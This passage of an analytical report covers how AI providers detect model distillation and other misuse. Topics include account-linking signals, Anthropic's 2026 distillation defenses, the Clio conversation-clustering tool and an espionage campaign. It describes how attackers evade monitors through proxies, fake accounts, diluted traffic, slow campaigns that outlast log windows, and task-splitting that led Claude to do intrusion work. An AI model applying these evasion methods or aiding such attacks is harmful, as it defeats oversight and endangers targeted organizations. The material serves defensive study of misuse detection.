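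The share of innocent requests blocked can also change greatly with the denominator. On the 11 unfamiliar groups of tasks, the monitor with exact knowledge blocked 25.49% of matched controls. In one of the simulated traffic streams, matched controls were only 0.061% of innocent requests, so blocking a quarter of them would affect about 155 innocent requests per million, compared with up to 2,000 at TwinGate's 0.2%. Sun and colleagues warn that counting this way can understate a monitor's harm to innocent users, and in another of their streams matched controls were 4.99% of innocent requests, about 80 times the share. A provider might still accept the 155 refusals per million, but they would fall repeatedly on the same kinds of programmers, and no provider has an exact map from requests to harmful uses.

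### Copying a model from unlinked accounts

The same problem arises when the attacker wants many ordinary answers instead of a few dangerous ones. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) simulated distillation attacks inside real chat traffic and tried to detect them from the text alone. Each attack used 50 accounts, which together sent about 1,640 requests a week, so no account was busier than a typical user.

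The monitor summarizes the topics of each account's requests and looks for a group of accounts that differ from normal traffic in the same way. It then compares the most unusual group with the most unusual groups of past weeks. Innocent users also form groups, for example when students work on the same homework, so the monitor can detect an attack only if it stands out more than these groups do.

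Khilar fixed the design and ran it on 17 later weeks of traffic. The table compares a detector sensitive to how far accounts deviate from normal with one that uses only the direction of the deviation.

| | Detector using size | Detector using direction |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks with a false alarm | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| *Weeks in which it caught the attack* | | |
| Requests from a mathematics dataset | 86% | 100% |
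| The same, with half replaced by ordinary chat requests | 0% | 57% |
| Ordinary chat requests only | 0% | 0% |

Mixing in ordinary requests makes an account's deviation smaller but doesn't change its direction, so the second detector still works. Neither detector finds attackers who send only ordinary requests, because innocent groups can behave the same way. If an innocent group behaves exactly like the attacker in a share π of weeks, a monitor that allows false alarms in a share α of weeks can catch the attack in at most a share α/π of weeks. With π at 10% and α at 1%, that is at most one week in ten.

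Hiding this well limits how much an attacker can copy, because ordinary requests teach the copied model little. Suppose a fraction *p* of normal requests is useful for copying. If the provider knows which accounts to watch, an attacker who sends *n* requests can add only about √(2*p*(1 − *p*)*n* ln(1/α)) useful ones before the difference becomes detectable. With *p* at 1.48%, twelve weeks at 1,640 requests a week would include about 290 useful requests anyway and allow about 51 more. Running for four times as long would only double the extra 51. In the experiments, attacks that no detector caught gave a small model at most 42% of the improvement that the most visible attack gave. The experiments used one very small model and one mathematics test, so the exact figure may not carry over.

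The monitor also has serious weaknesses. In its tests, the 50 attacking accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts monitored, and Khilar found no detector that was both reliable and sensitive at shares of 2.5% or less. At a provider with 100,000 active accounts, 50 would be 0.05%. An attack that grew slowly during the weeks used to set the baseline cut the better detector's success from 98% to 32%, which is another case of the moving baseline problem. An honest customer who ran a standard mathematics test from ten accounts set off the alarm every week, so a person has to review each alarm before anyone loses an account.

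### Evidence and limits from outside the text

Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs either information that the requests don't contain or some control over what people can do with the answers. The options they list include linking accounts reliably, using payment and reputation, making new identities harder to obtain, limiting request rates, and restricting tools.

The hypothetical monitor with data on who shared answers suggests that linking accounts has the largest effect. The links don't have to be complete. When Khilar gave the monitor the accounts that made up 30% of an attack, it found 96–100% of all the attacking accounts by looking for others that deviated in the same direction. That test assumed that the provider knew the size of the attack and could set its threshold with hindsight, so live results would be worse. Still, it suggests that providers could sensibly use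 payment or network records to identify a few accounts and the text of the requests to help find the rest.

Making new accounts expensive works better against bulk abuse than against a single harmful task. On the unfamiliar tasks, an attack with no defense in place used about 3.5 accounts on average. If each new account cost $10, that would add $35, which wouldn't deter a serious criminal. A distillation attack with 24,000 accounts would cost $240,000. Honest new users would also have to pay, although a provider could refund them in credit.

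Another approach, based on the comparison of returning and one-time customers, is to make honest people easier to recognize. If most legitimate security professionals join a verification programme, the provider can be stricter with unknown accounts that make the same requests, and it will refuse fewer innocent people than if those professionals were unverified. Privacy-preserving credentials could extend this to people who don't want to give their names. A credential could let someone prove that they are a distinct person without revealing which one, making it hard for one attacker to pose as fifty customers.

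Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that checking identities is harder for an API than for a company that rents out large computers. Renting computers for training involves a few large customers and long jobs, while API traffic consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by programs. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for governing the use of trained models and finds that fifteen are based on technology that a major provider already has in production. These mechanisms may still fail to stop a determined attacker, and Ansari lists requests spread over fake identities among the remaining threats.

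A provider can restrict a model's tools without knowing who is asking. If the model acts through tools that the provider controls, the provider can run its code in an isolated environment, or let it test only systems that the customer has proved they own. An attacker might still get every piece of help but couldn't use it against a victim through that service. This protects well against agents that carry out attacks themselves, but much less when the answer is text or code, which the customer can copy and use elsewhere.

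## Campaigns to copy Claude: how distillation was detected and reduced in 2026

Distillation is one of the easier kinds of abuse to detect by watching traffic over time, because a developer may need hundreds of thousands or millions of Claude's answers to train a useful copy, while someone who wants a single dangerous recipe can stop after a few requests. Even late detection is useful, since a provider that recognizes a campaign when a fifth of the answers have been collected can keep the rival from getting the rest.

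Each request can look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst who works from real data and shows complete reasoning. Many honest companies use similar prompts. The pattern becomes clear when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Suppose requests of this kind are only 1% more common among distillers than among honest customers, so that each adds about 0.01 to the log odds of abuse. From the earlier starting value of −9.21, an account that sends 700 such requests reaches about −2.2, or a probability of roughly 10%. If the provider knows that two such accounts belong to one customer, their combined requests raise the log odds from the same starting value to about 4.7, or 99%. Requests written from one template aren't independent, so the 99% isn't reliable,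 but linking the second account still adds far more evidence than a closer reading of any one request could.

### The three campaigns of February 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese labs of using proxy services and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get access anyway and collect over 16 million exchanges.

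| Lab | Exchanges | What the requests targeted | Evidence for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers to sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, agents that use tools | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
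| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, agents that use tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the public product roadmap |

MiniMax's campaign was almost 90 times the size of DeepSeek's, so a volume alarm that caught MiniMax could easily miss DeepSeek. Each DeepSeek request was probably more useful than a MiniMax one. Some asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, and the grades could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. Others tried to get Claude to write out step-by-step reasoning.

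Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types that reached Claude in several ways, and Anthropic says this variety made the campaign harder to recognize as a single operation. Since there were fewer than 1,000 accounts, they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, about five times the average per account across all three campaigns.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Honest customers also try new models quickly, but a large group of supposedly unrelated accounts switching together is unusual.

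### How Anthropic linked the accounts

Sun and colleagues' theoretical limit applies to a provider that has only the text of the requests, but Anthropic had much more information. The table lists the signals it reported in February, with an innocent explanation for each.

| Signal | Honest customers who could produce it |
|---|---|
| Repetitive prompts on a few narrow subjects | A business processing a large archive |
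| Synchronized timing across accounts | Companies that schedule jobs at midnight |
| Shared payment methods | An employer paying for several teams |
| Shared IP addresses | People at one university or behind one corporate network |
| Similar request metadata | Customers using the same software |
| Reports from other companies that observed the same actors | Customers whom another provider suspected by mistake |

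These innocent explanations tend to occur together. Twenty students in one laboratory might share a network, a credit card, a prompt template and a deadline, and so trigger four signals for one reason. A monitor that treated the four signals as independent would greatly overestimate the probability of abuse. Repetition and scale probably help most in ruling out innocent explanations, since a laboratory would not normally have hundreds of accounts under false identities.

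Some of these signals are more useful for attributing a campaign than for detecting it. A match with the public profile of a lab's employee is strong evidence of who is responsible, but investigators have to suspect the account before they look for one. Anthropic expresses high confidence in all three attributions, but outsiders can't check them because it describes the kinds of evidence without publishing the records. It also gives no estimate of how often such attributions are wrong.

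Proxy services make distillation harder to detect. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. If a tenth of an account's requests are for distillation, most of what the provider sees is ordinary use, such as homework or coding. Even when half the requests were for distillation, one of Khilar's two detectors missed the attack.

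Opening accounts under false identities already breaks the rules, so Anthropic can avoid part of this problem by closing the network without working out which requests were for distillation. Closing it cuts off the other people who bought access through the proxy too. Anthropic also strengthened identity checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

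### Campaigns made of real conversations

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes larger campaigns and one that is much harder to recognize from the text. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that the company disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, in eight months. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over nine times the February total for three labs. The average was about 1.6 million exchanges a day, and the peak was nearly twice as high.

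Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek sent their own customers' live conversations to Claude and used its replies as training data. Some of the conversations contained sensitive information. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that in one case, a request for analysis of closed-circuit television surveillance was linked to China's People's Liberation Army.

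Requests like these come from real people who want different things, so they lack the narrow focus and repetition that exposed the February campaigns. Khilar's detectors never caught attacks made only of ordinary chat, though the copy also learned little mathematics from such requests. That weakness may matter less to a chatbot company, whose model has to answer exactly the questions its customers ask. The remaining evidence is mostly in the accounts, the network connections and the volume of requests.

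Anthropic says only one of the misuse cases in the September report involved Claude Fable or Mythos, its strongest models, and that case was distillation.

### What the US agencies advise

Other American providers have reported similar campaigns. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* notes that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025. In February 2026 Google cited a 100,000-query attack on its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. That is less than DeepSeek's total at Anthropic and under a thousandth of Alibaba's. A medium-sized business could send that many requests in an ordinary month, so volume alone would be a poor way to detect such an attack.

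In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that names Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies assess that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe a gray market of proxies, known as transfer stations, and bulk purchases of premium subscriptions that teams of developers share. When a provider blocks one route, automated systems switch to another.

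Some details in the advisory can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out at the start of the year. The agencies may have merged several periods into one list, but the error is a reason to treat the list with some caution.

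The advice on detection relies mainly on how accounts behave. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists these indicators:

- use around the clock, without the idle periods of a human user
- an unusual balance between subscription and API usage
- new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage
- coordinated behavior across a pool of accounts
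- sudden changes in identifying metadata

Most of these would still work when the requests are real conversations. The first is probably getting weaker, though, because an honest developer can now leave an agent running all night. The second and third are useful because a subscription has a fixed price. A distiller gets the most for its money by using every subscription to the limit, while most subscribers leave much of theirs unused. A heavy user who buys a subscription for one big project could look like a distiller for a week.

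The agencies also want model developers, cloud companies and API resellers to share IP addresses, domains, query volumes and timing patterns. Sharing matters most for small campaigns. If a distiller splits 300,000 requests equally among six providers, each sees only 50,000 and might not investigate.

Their other main recommendation is to give suspected distillers worse training material. A provider can vary its responses, limit the depth of the reasoning, make the style inconsistent, or quietly send the requests to a less capable model. Once it has confirmed the abuse, it can alter the responses without telling the customer. Operators may not notice slightly worse answers, whereas a ban prompts them to open new accounts.

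NSA, CISA and FBI say that companies distilling models use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore proposes TARS, a method designed to make changes that are hard to notice. It alters the sentences in a model's written reasoning that most influence the final answer. Models trained on the altered reasoning learned less than models trained on the original, and the text stayed coherent, unlike with competing methods. The altered reasoning may still be worse for honest readers, because the sentences that most influence the answer are probably the ones a person would want when checking it.

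Silent changes also harm customers whom the monitor flags by mistake. These customers get worse answers but no refusal they could appeal, so the provider doesn't learn about its mistakes from appeals. The problem is worst for safety testers, whose published results would describe a model that nobody else uses. The agencies recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators when the model changes, which protects those the provider already knows.

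### Anthropic's October defenses

On October 12, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The methods mainly protect Claude's reasoning, which it writes out before replying. Anthropic considers this the most valuable data for a distiller, presumably because a model learns more from the steps of a solution than from the answer alone. The company's work covered the movement of reasoning between accounts, a classifier, and penalties for persistent abusers.

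**Limits on moving reasoning.** In a long conversation, the developer's program normally sends Claude's earlier reasoning back with each new request, in pieces called thinking blocks, so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic now checks where this reasoning came from and whether the conversation before it has changed. According to *Preserved thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the API can leave out a thinking block from another account if that account is no longer in good standing. The request still succeeds, but the model answers without that reasoning. A ban can therefore make the reasoning an account has already collected less useful. Anthropic also restricts moving reasoning from its more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards.

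This should make it more effective to add up evidence by account. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that distillers had used proxy networks to probe Claude's protected reasoning repeatedly. Suppose a classifier catches half of such attempts and the provider bans an account after three flags. If an operator spreads 20 attempts across 20 accounts, each account gets at most one flag and none is banned. If the operator has to make all 20 from one account, the chance of getting fewer than three flags is about 0.02%. The provider gets this advantage without having to link accounts.

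The second defense is a **two-stage classifier** that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic calls it "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons". Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for one version of the bioweapon safeguards, after a lot of effort. The same robustness protects better against distillation, because a single successful attack may be enough to obtain a dangerous recipe, but a distiller has to repeat the attack a very large number of times, and each repetition gives the provider another chance to notice.

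Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1%, presumably per request. This rate is easier to accept for distillation than for weapons because distillation is more common. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic answers a billion requests a day and 3 million of them come from distillers, as at Alibaba's peak. A classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate per request would block 2.7 million distillation requests and about 1 million legitimate ones. Its precision would be 73%, compared with 8% in the earlier example, where abuse was 30 times rarer.

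**Penalties for persistent abusers.** Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. It also caps usage and charges for some blocked requests. When blocked requests are free, an operator pays only for the attempts that succeed. If every attempt costs *c* and a share *s* of them gets through, each success takes 1/*s* attempts on average and costs *c*/*s*. When 2% get through, that is 50 times the normal price. The charge may not deter an operator who uses stolen cards, since the victims of the theft pay it.

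The charge should usually be trivial for honest customers. If 0.1% of requests are wrongly blocked and every retry succeeds, the bill rises by about 0.1%. But errors aren't spread evenly, and customers whose legitimate work resembles distillation could pay for blocked requests repeatedly. The Tribune describes the charge as a measure against persistent abusers, so customers who are only occasionally blocked may not pay it.

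### What the fall of 90 to 99% measures

The headline figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract, which is now "10 to 100 times lower" than before. If distillers used to collect 100 billion of these tokens, they would now collect between 1 billion and 10 billion. The drop in reasoning tokens doesn't mean that they also collect 90% fewer ordinary answers, which can still train a model.

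Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognizes. Suppose it recognized all 100 units of extraction before the new defenses, which then reduced this to 5. If distillers had moved another 15 units to methods Anthropic didn't recognize, the measured fall would be 95% but the real fall would be 80%. This is a realistic worry because earlier campaigns moved to new accounts soon after bans.

It is hard to attribute the fall to any one layer, because the figure covers all the methods together. The February bans alone can't have been enough, since the Alibaba campaign followed them and was far larger. The limits on moving reasoning can be applied without first identifying the distiller. The classifier and the charges complement each other, because a higher block rate raises the charge per success. Distillers may adapt to one layer faster than to another.

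### Costs to honest developers

The new check on reasoning can break legitimate programs that change earlier parts of a conversation. An agent that has worked for hours may replace old messages with a summary to save space (context compaction). Other programs insert reminders or change the available tools partway through. Anthropic warns on its help page that all of these may need adjustment.

An edit by the customer's program can invalidate the reasoning in every later reply, according to Anthropic's *Context editing*. For accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, the API rejects a request that sends back invalidated reasoning, unless the developer chooses to drop it. Dropping it keeps the program running, but Claude loses its earlier reasoning and may do the task less well. Developers can avoid the problem on recent models by letting Anthropic's servers manage the context, but this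 makes their software harder to move to another provider.

Researchers who train models are probably the most likely to be wrongly blocked. In November, a doctoral student named Shao at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology complained on X that Anthropic had treated a research project as training a competing model. Shao reported using an open model to generate training examples, and Claude to submit jobs and analyze the results. With that setup, none of Claude's text needs to enter the training data. But Shao described terminated sessions, a forced switch from Claude Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5, and blocks on work that involved fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

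*Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report on the complaint, has a headline about mass blocking of paying users, but its evidence is this one person's account. Anthropic hadn't commented, so nobody outside the company knows which activity caused the restrictions. The case is still a plausible matched control, because grading answers and running training experiments are normal parts of academic research and also appear in Anthropic's description of the campaigns.

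Anthropic says its defenses have also cost it significant revenue and turned away trillions of tokens of traffic. A smaller provider might find it harder to refuse that much business, and distillers can move to whichever provider is least strict.

### Replies and criticism

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations. Alibaba did not immediately answer a request for comment in September. Neither did Z.ai in October, when Anthropic accused it of trying to distill Claude's capabilities while developing GLM-5.3. China's commerce ministry denied the US agencies' allegations and said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models". A foreign ministry spokesperson asked the US to stop "making false accusations and smearing China".

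Critics object to where Anthropic draws the line as well as to its evidence. Training on another model's output is common, and Fortune (2026) raises the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that some prominent early research on reasoning models relied on Google's Gemini. Shao accused Anthropic of a double standard, since AI labs train on huge amounts of other people's data while restricting what paying customers do with theirs. Technology companies made a related point in an open letter, described in *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, that urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unlawful extraction.

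Anthropic says the February campaigns used fraudulent accounts to violate its terms of service and regional restrictions. This complaint is narrower than theft and easier to defend because it doesn't depend on who owns a model's answers. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter because it competes with the accused labs and supports US limits on chip exports to China. It argues that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are.

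Sources disagree about how much the labs gained from distillation. Anthropic attributes the rapid progress of Chinese models partly to copying, and the US agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. But according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the simplest explanation of that model's strength is that Z.ai is very good at building models, having worked on the GLM series since 2021. Both explanations could be partly true. If the October defenses hold and other providers adopt similar ones, labs that depended heavily on Claude's reasoning should fall further behind. The next generation of Chinese models should therefore be better evidence of how much distillation helped than the number of exchanges is.

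## Reading stored conversations for patterns: Clio, an espionage case and the limits on keeping logs

A campaign to copy a model creates so much traffic that the volume can reveal it. Many other operations are far smaller, and to find them a provider often has to search past conversations for something that several of them share.

Staff can't read millions of conversations, and most customers wouldn't want them to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool Anthropic built that uses AI models to read the conversations instead. The name is short for "Claude insights and observations".

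### How Clio works

Clio takes a sample of conversations and processes them in one batch:

1. A small model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, in a sentence or two. Its instructions are to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Another model turns each summary into an embedding.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a fixed number of clusters, *k*. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its members, and repeats.
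4. A larger model reads 50 summaries from each cluster, along with 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and description.
5. Models group the clusters under broader headings, and analysts browse them as a map or a tree.

Clio groups summaries of conversations, not the original texts, so two conversations with completely different wording can be put in the same cluster. A search for matching text would have missed several of the abusive operations it found.

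Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. That assumes an average conversation of 1,000 tokens. An agent's session can be 100 times as long, and summarizing one of that length would cost more than 50 times as much at the same prices.

Anthropic keeps the value of *k* secret because knowing it would help someone work out how much coordinated activity could pass without forming its own cluster. A cluster's title can also miss a small campaign. Suppose a provider samples 1% of 10 million conversations and sorts them into 1,000 clusters of about 100. A campaign of 1,000 conversations contributes about ten to the sample. Even if all ten land in one cluster, only about five of the 50 summaries that the larger model reads will come from the campaign, so the title will probably describe the other 45. Tamkin and colleagues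 say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

### Privacy protections that don't apply to abuse investigations

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. Models omit private details from the summaries of conversations and again from the descriptions of clusters. Clio also drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information. Anthropic doesn't publish the minimums. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how to extract private information from Clio's output, uses 50 conversations as an example.

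The audit uses a scale from 1, which identifies an individual, to 5, which identifies nobody. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw texts scored 1 or 2. After the first summaries this fell to 1.5%, and no cluster description scored below 4. But 5,000 conversations make few clusters, only 50 if each holds 100, and finding no leaks among 50 is consistent with a true leak rate of several percent. The privacy layers may also fail together, since most of them rely on Claude models following similar instructions. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk and don't offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

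When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the audit, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. This is practical, because a minimum number of accounts could hide the small groups that investigators want to find. But the most reassuring test results therefore apply to a different use of the tool.

### What Clio found

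To test accuracy, the team ran Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. It assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such topics and partly to overlap between the categories. Staff also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and judged 96% accurate.

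These tests measure how well Clio sorts conversations by topic. They don't show how much abuse it finds, since it could correctly sort a spam operation's conversations into a cluster that no analyst opens.

Search-engine spam is the best example of abuse that no single conversation revealed. Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but Anthropic staff investigated the accounts, found a coordinated operation and banned it. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually ban an account for one such violation, but it banned these because they were coordinated. Clio also led staff to several accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

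Anthropic has also used Clio to find mistakes in its classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, and the team compared the average rating in each cluster with the share the classifiers had flagged. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, so the team had reason to examine the clusters where they disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged résumé advice, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This method can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers both make.

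Since then, Anthropic has described a related monitor for models that operate a computer. It summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries, which helps detect activities such as click fraud, where each step looks harmless. The clustering monitor by Brown and colleagues extends this idea by grouping requests while the customer waits.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

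The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs for separate instances of Claude and tracked the results. Each job looked legitimate on its own. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as investigators identified them, and it made the case public on November 13. It hasn't published the date of the first activity, so outsiders can't calculate how long the campaign went unnoticed. The campaign's work spanned multiple sessions over several days, which gives a rough minimum.

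Anthropic also has not disclosed which signal started the inquiry. It says that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. That suggests evidence added up over time, but the trigger could have been anything from an automatic count of flags to an analyst noticing an unusually busy account.

The investigators' other evidence came from looking at many requests together. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type them. Claude received far more text than it produced, which fit the analysis of stolen data better than a person asking for explanations. A legitimate overnight batch job can also produce both patterns.

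The list of targets was probably stronger evidence. Claude worked on each target in a separate context, so one session might look like a security firm testing a client. Together, the sessions showed one customer probing about 30 unrelated organizations in several countries, including government agencies. A large security firm could have that many clients, but it could also prove that they had hired it.

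Searching logs is slow compared with attacks like these. In one example from the campaign, Claude needed two to six hours to get into a database, extract its contents and sort them, while the human operator needed 5 to 20 minutes. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, one criminal group went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. A nightly search would typically find such a break-in after it was over, but it could still limit the damage by exposing the attacker's other accounts before they are used against the next victims.

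### How investigators tie accounts together

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, leads come from its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Investigators then have to work out which other accounts belong to the same operation, and the evidence for this varied considerably across the September cases.

One person in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news in Bengali. A script requested the same batch every time: 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic lists the script and this output format among the operation's identifying features. It found at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, which is consistent with about 100 batches, or three or four per account. That is far too few to trigger a volume alarm on any one account, but 29 unrelated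 customers would be unlikely to all request exactly that batch.

The members of a second operation, aligned with an Iranian opposition group, shared no account infrastructure and did not visibly coordinate. Investigators could connect them only through what they wrote, because payment and network records would not have shown a link. Every workspace contained the same operating instructions, the members used the same AI agent, and at least four of them worked for the group's official media outlets.

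Some links between accounts are much weaker. In two of three related cases of surveillance by Chinese security bodies, Anthropic saw the same exit point of a commercial virtual private network (VPN), a service that hides a user's location. Thousands of strangers can share an exit point, so a match is little more than a reason to compare the accounts more closely.

Even a correct link doesn't show that every account did something wrong. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian team writing software for attack drones, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. If a provider's rule is to exclude the people involved, it should ban all nine. But if the link is mistaken, the provider will ban those eight with no apparent reason for it in their own conversations.

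OpenAI's reports also describe groups that return after a ban. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a golf-themed message from a scam network that OpenAI had already reported in 2025. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a returning influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. To recognize a returning group, a provider has to keep some record of what the group did before.

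### What threat reports can prove

A published case shows that a detection method has worked at least once. If someone else independently reached the same conclusion, the case can also show that the provider identified the right culprit. For example, Anthropic describes hackers who used hotel Wi-Fi to reach Ukrainian officials and drone makers, and Microsoft had published its own account of the technique in July 2026.

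We can't calculate recall from these cases, because nobody knows how many operations the provider missed. They also aren't a representative sample of the ones it caught. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity for its September report, not typical misuse. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. That number could rise because abuse increases, detection improves, or the company decides to publish more.

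Tips from outsiders are the closest thing to a measure of what a provider misses. Anthropic found two of the nine influence operations in the September report through such tips. An investigative project that tracks the Russian mercenary group Wagner led it to one in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI's warning about a banned user who had come back led it to one in Kenya. The count leaves out operations that nobody noticed, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's own monitoring finds seven out of nine.

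But a provider could use tips to estimate recall. If journalists and other AI companies reported 20 operations in a year, and the provider had already found 14 of them, its recall would be about 70% for the kind of operations that outsiders notice. This method suits influence campaigns much better than weapons research, because influence campaigns have to appear in public to work. To make the calculation possible, the provider would have to publish how many tips concerned accounts it had already banned, as well as how many gave it new information.

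A provider's records also cover only part of each operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that a Chinese influence operator used more than one company's AI model.

### What a 30-day log leaves out

This analysis is possible only if the provider still has the conversations. Under terms published in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI normally deleted the text of API requests and replies within 30 days, while Google kept it for 55 days on its Gemini API to detect abuse. All three made exceptions. Anthropic could keep content that broke its rules for up to two years and the related safety scores for up to seven, and OpenAI could keep logs longer if the law required it. Approved customers could negotiate zero retention or an exemption from abuse logging. Companies revise these terms often, and individual contracts can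 differ.

A 30-day limit on logs is long enough to investigate a burst of activity but not a slow campaign. With a check that flags 1% of abusive requests, the earlier six-flag rule catches 93% of abusers who send 1,000 requests within a month. If an abuser spreads the same requests over six months, any 30-day period contains about 167 of them and fewer than two flags on average. The chance that the log contains at least six flags on a given day falls to about 0.7%.

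The provider can avoid this problem by deleting the text and keeping the flags, for example as a cumulative sum. Anthropic's rule on safety scores allows something similar. But an investigator who receives an alert in month six can then read only the last month of conversations. The provider also can't run an improved classifier on the deleted text to find what the old one missed.

The limit also matters during an investigation. If Anthropic had kept only a 30-day log when it detected the espionage campaign, then by the tenth day of the inquiry the oldest remaining conversations would have been from about 20 days before detection. The exception for flagged content helps with accounts already under suspicion, but not with a previously unflagged account that investigators first connect to the campaign on day ten.

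In one search, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and identified about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for both good and harm. The search would have missed a project that had used Claude heavily two months earlier and then stopped.

Attackers have no such limit on their own records. A Chinese-speaking espionage group in the same report saved its target lists, stolen passwords and progress notes between sessions so that Claude could continue where it had left off, and the group's records of its requests could easily outlast the provider's.

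Keeping everything for a year would solve some of these problems, but the provider would have to search it. At Clio's estimated price, summarizing a billion short conversations once would cost nearly half a million dollars, and investigators might want to repeat the search whenever they learn of a new kind of abuse. Storing the summaries would be cheaper than rereading the originals, but summaries useful to an investigator would also be fairly detailed records of what customers were doing.

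### Customers whose text the provider doesn't keep

Some businesses have good reasons to want zero retention. A hospital or law firm, for example, may have promised its clients that no other company will store their information. Clio leaves out organizations with zero-retention agreements, so Anthropic can't use it to find patterns in their traffic.

Limits on keeping logs can also hide misuse, as a case from May 2026 shows. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how well it spreads and evades the immune system. Investigators found that the request would normally have come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide what its users wrote, but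 its developers did their own programming through resellers and fake accounts outside that service, which gave investigators more evidence.

Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days, and scientists kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention. The developers also changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models.

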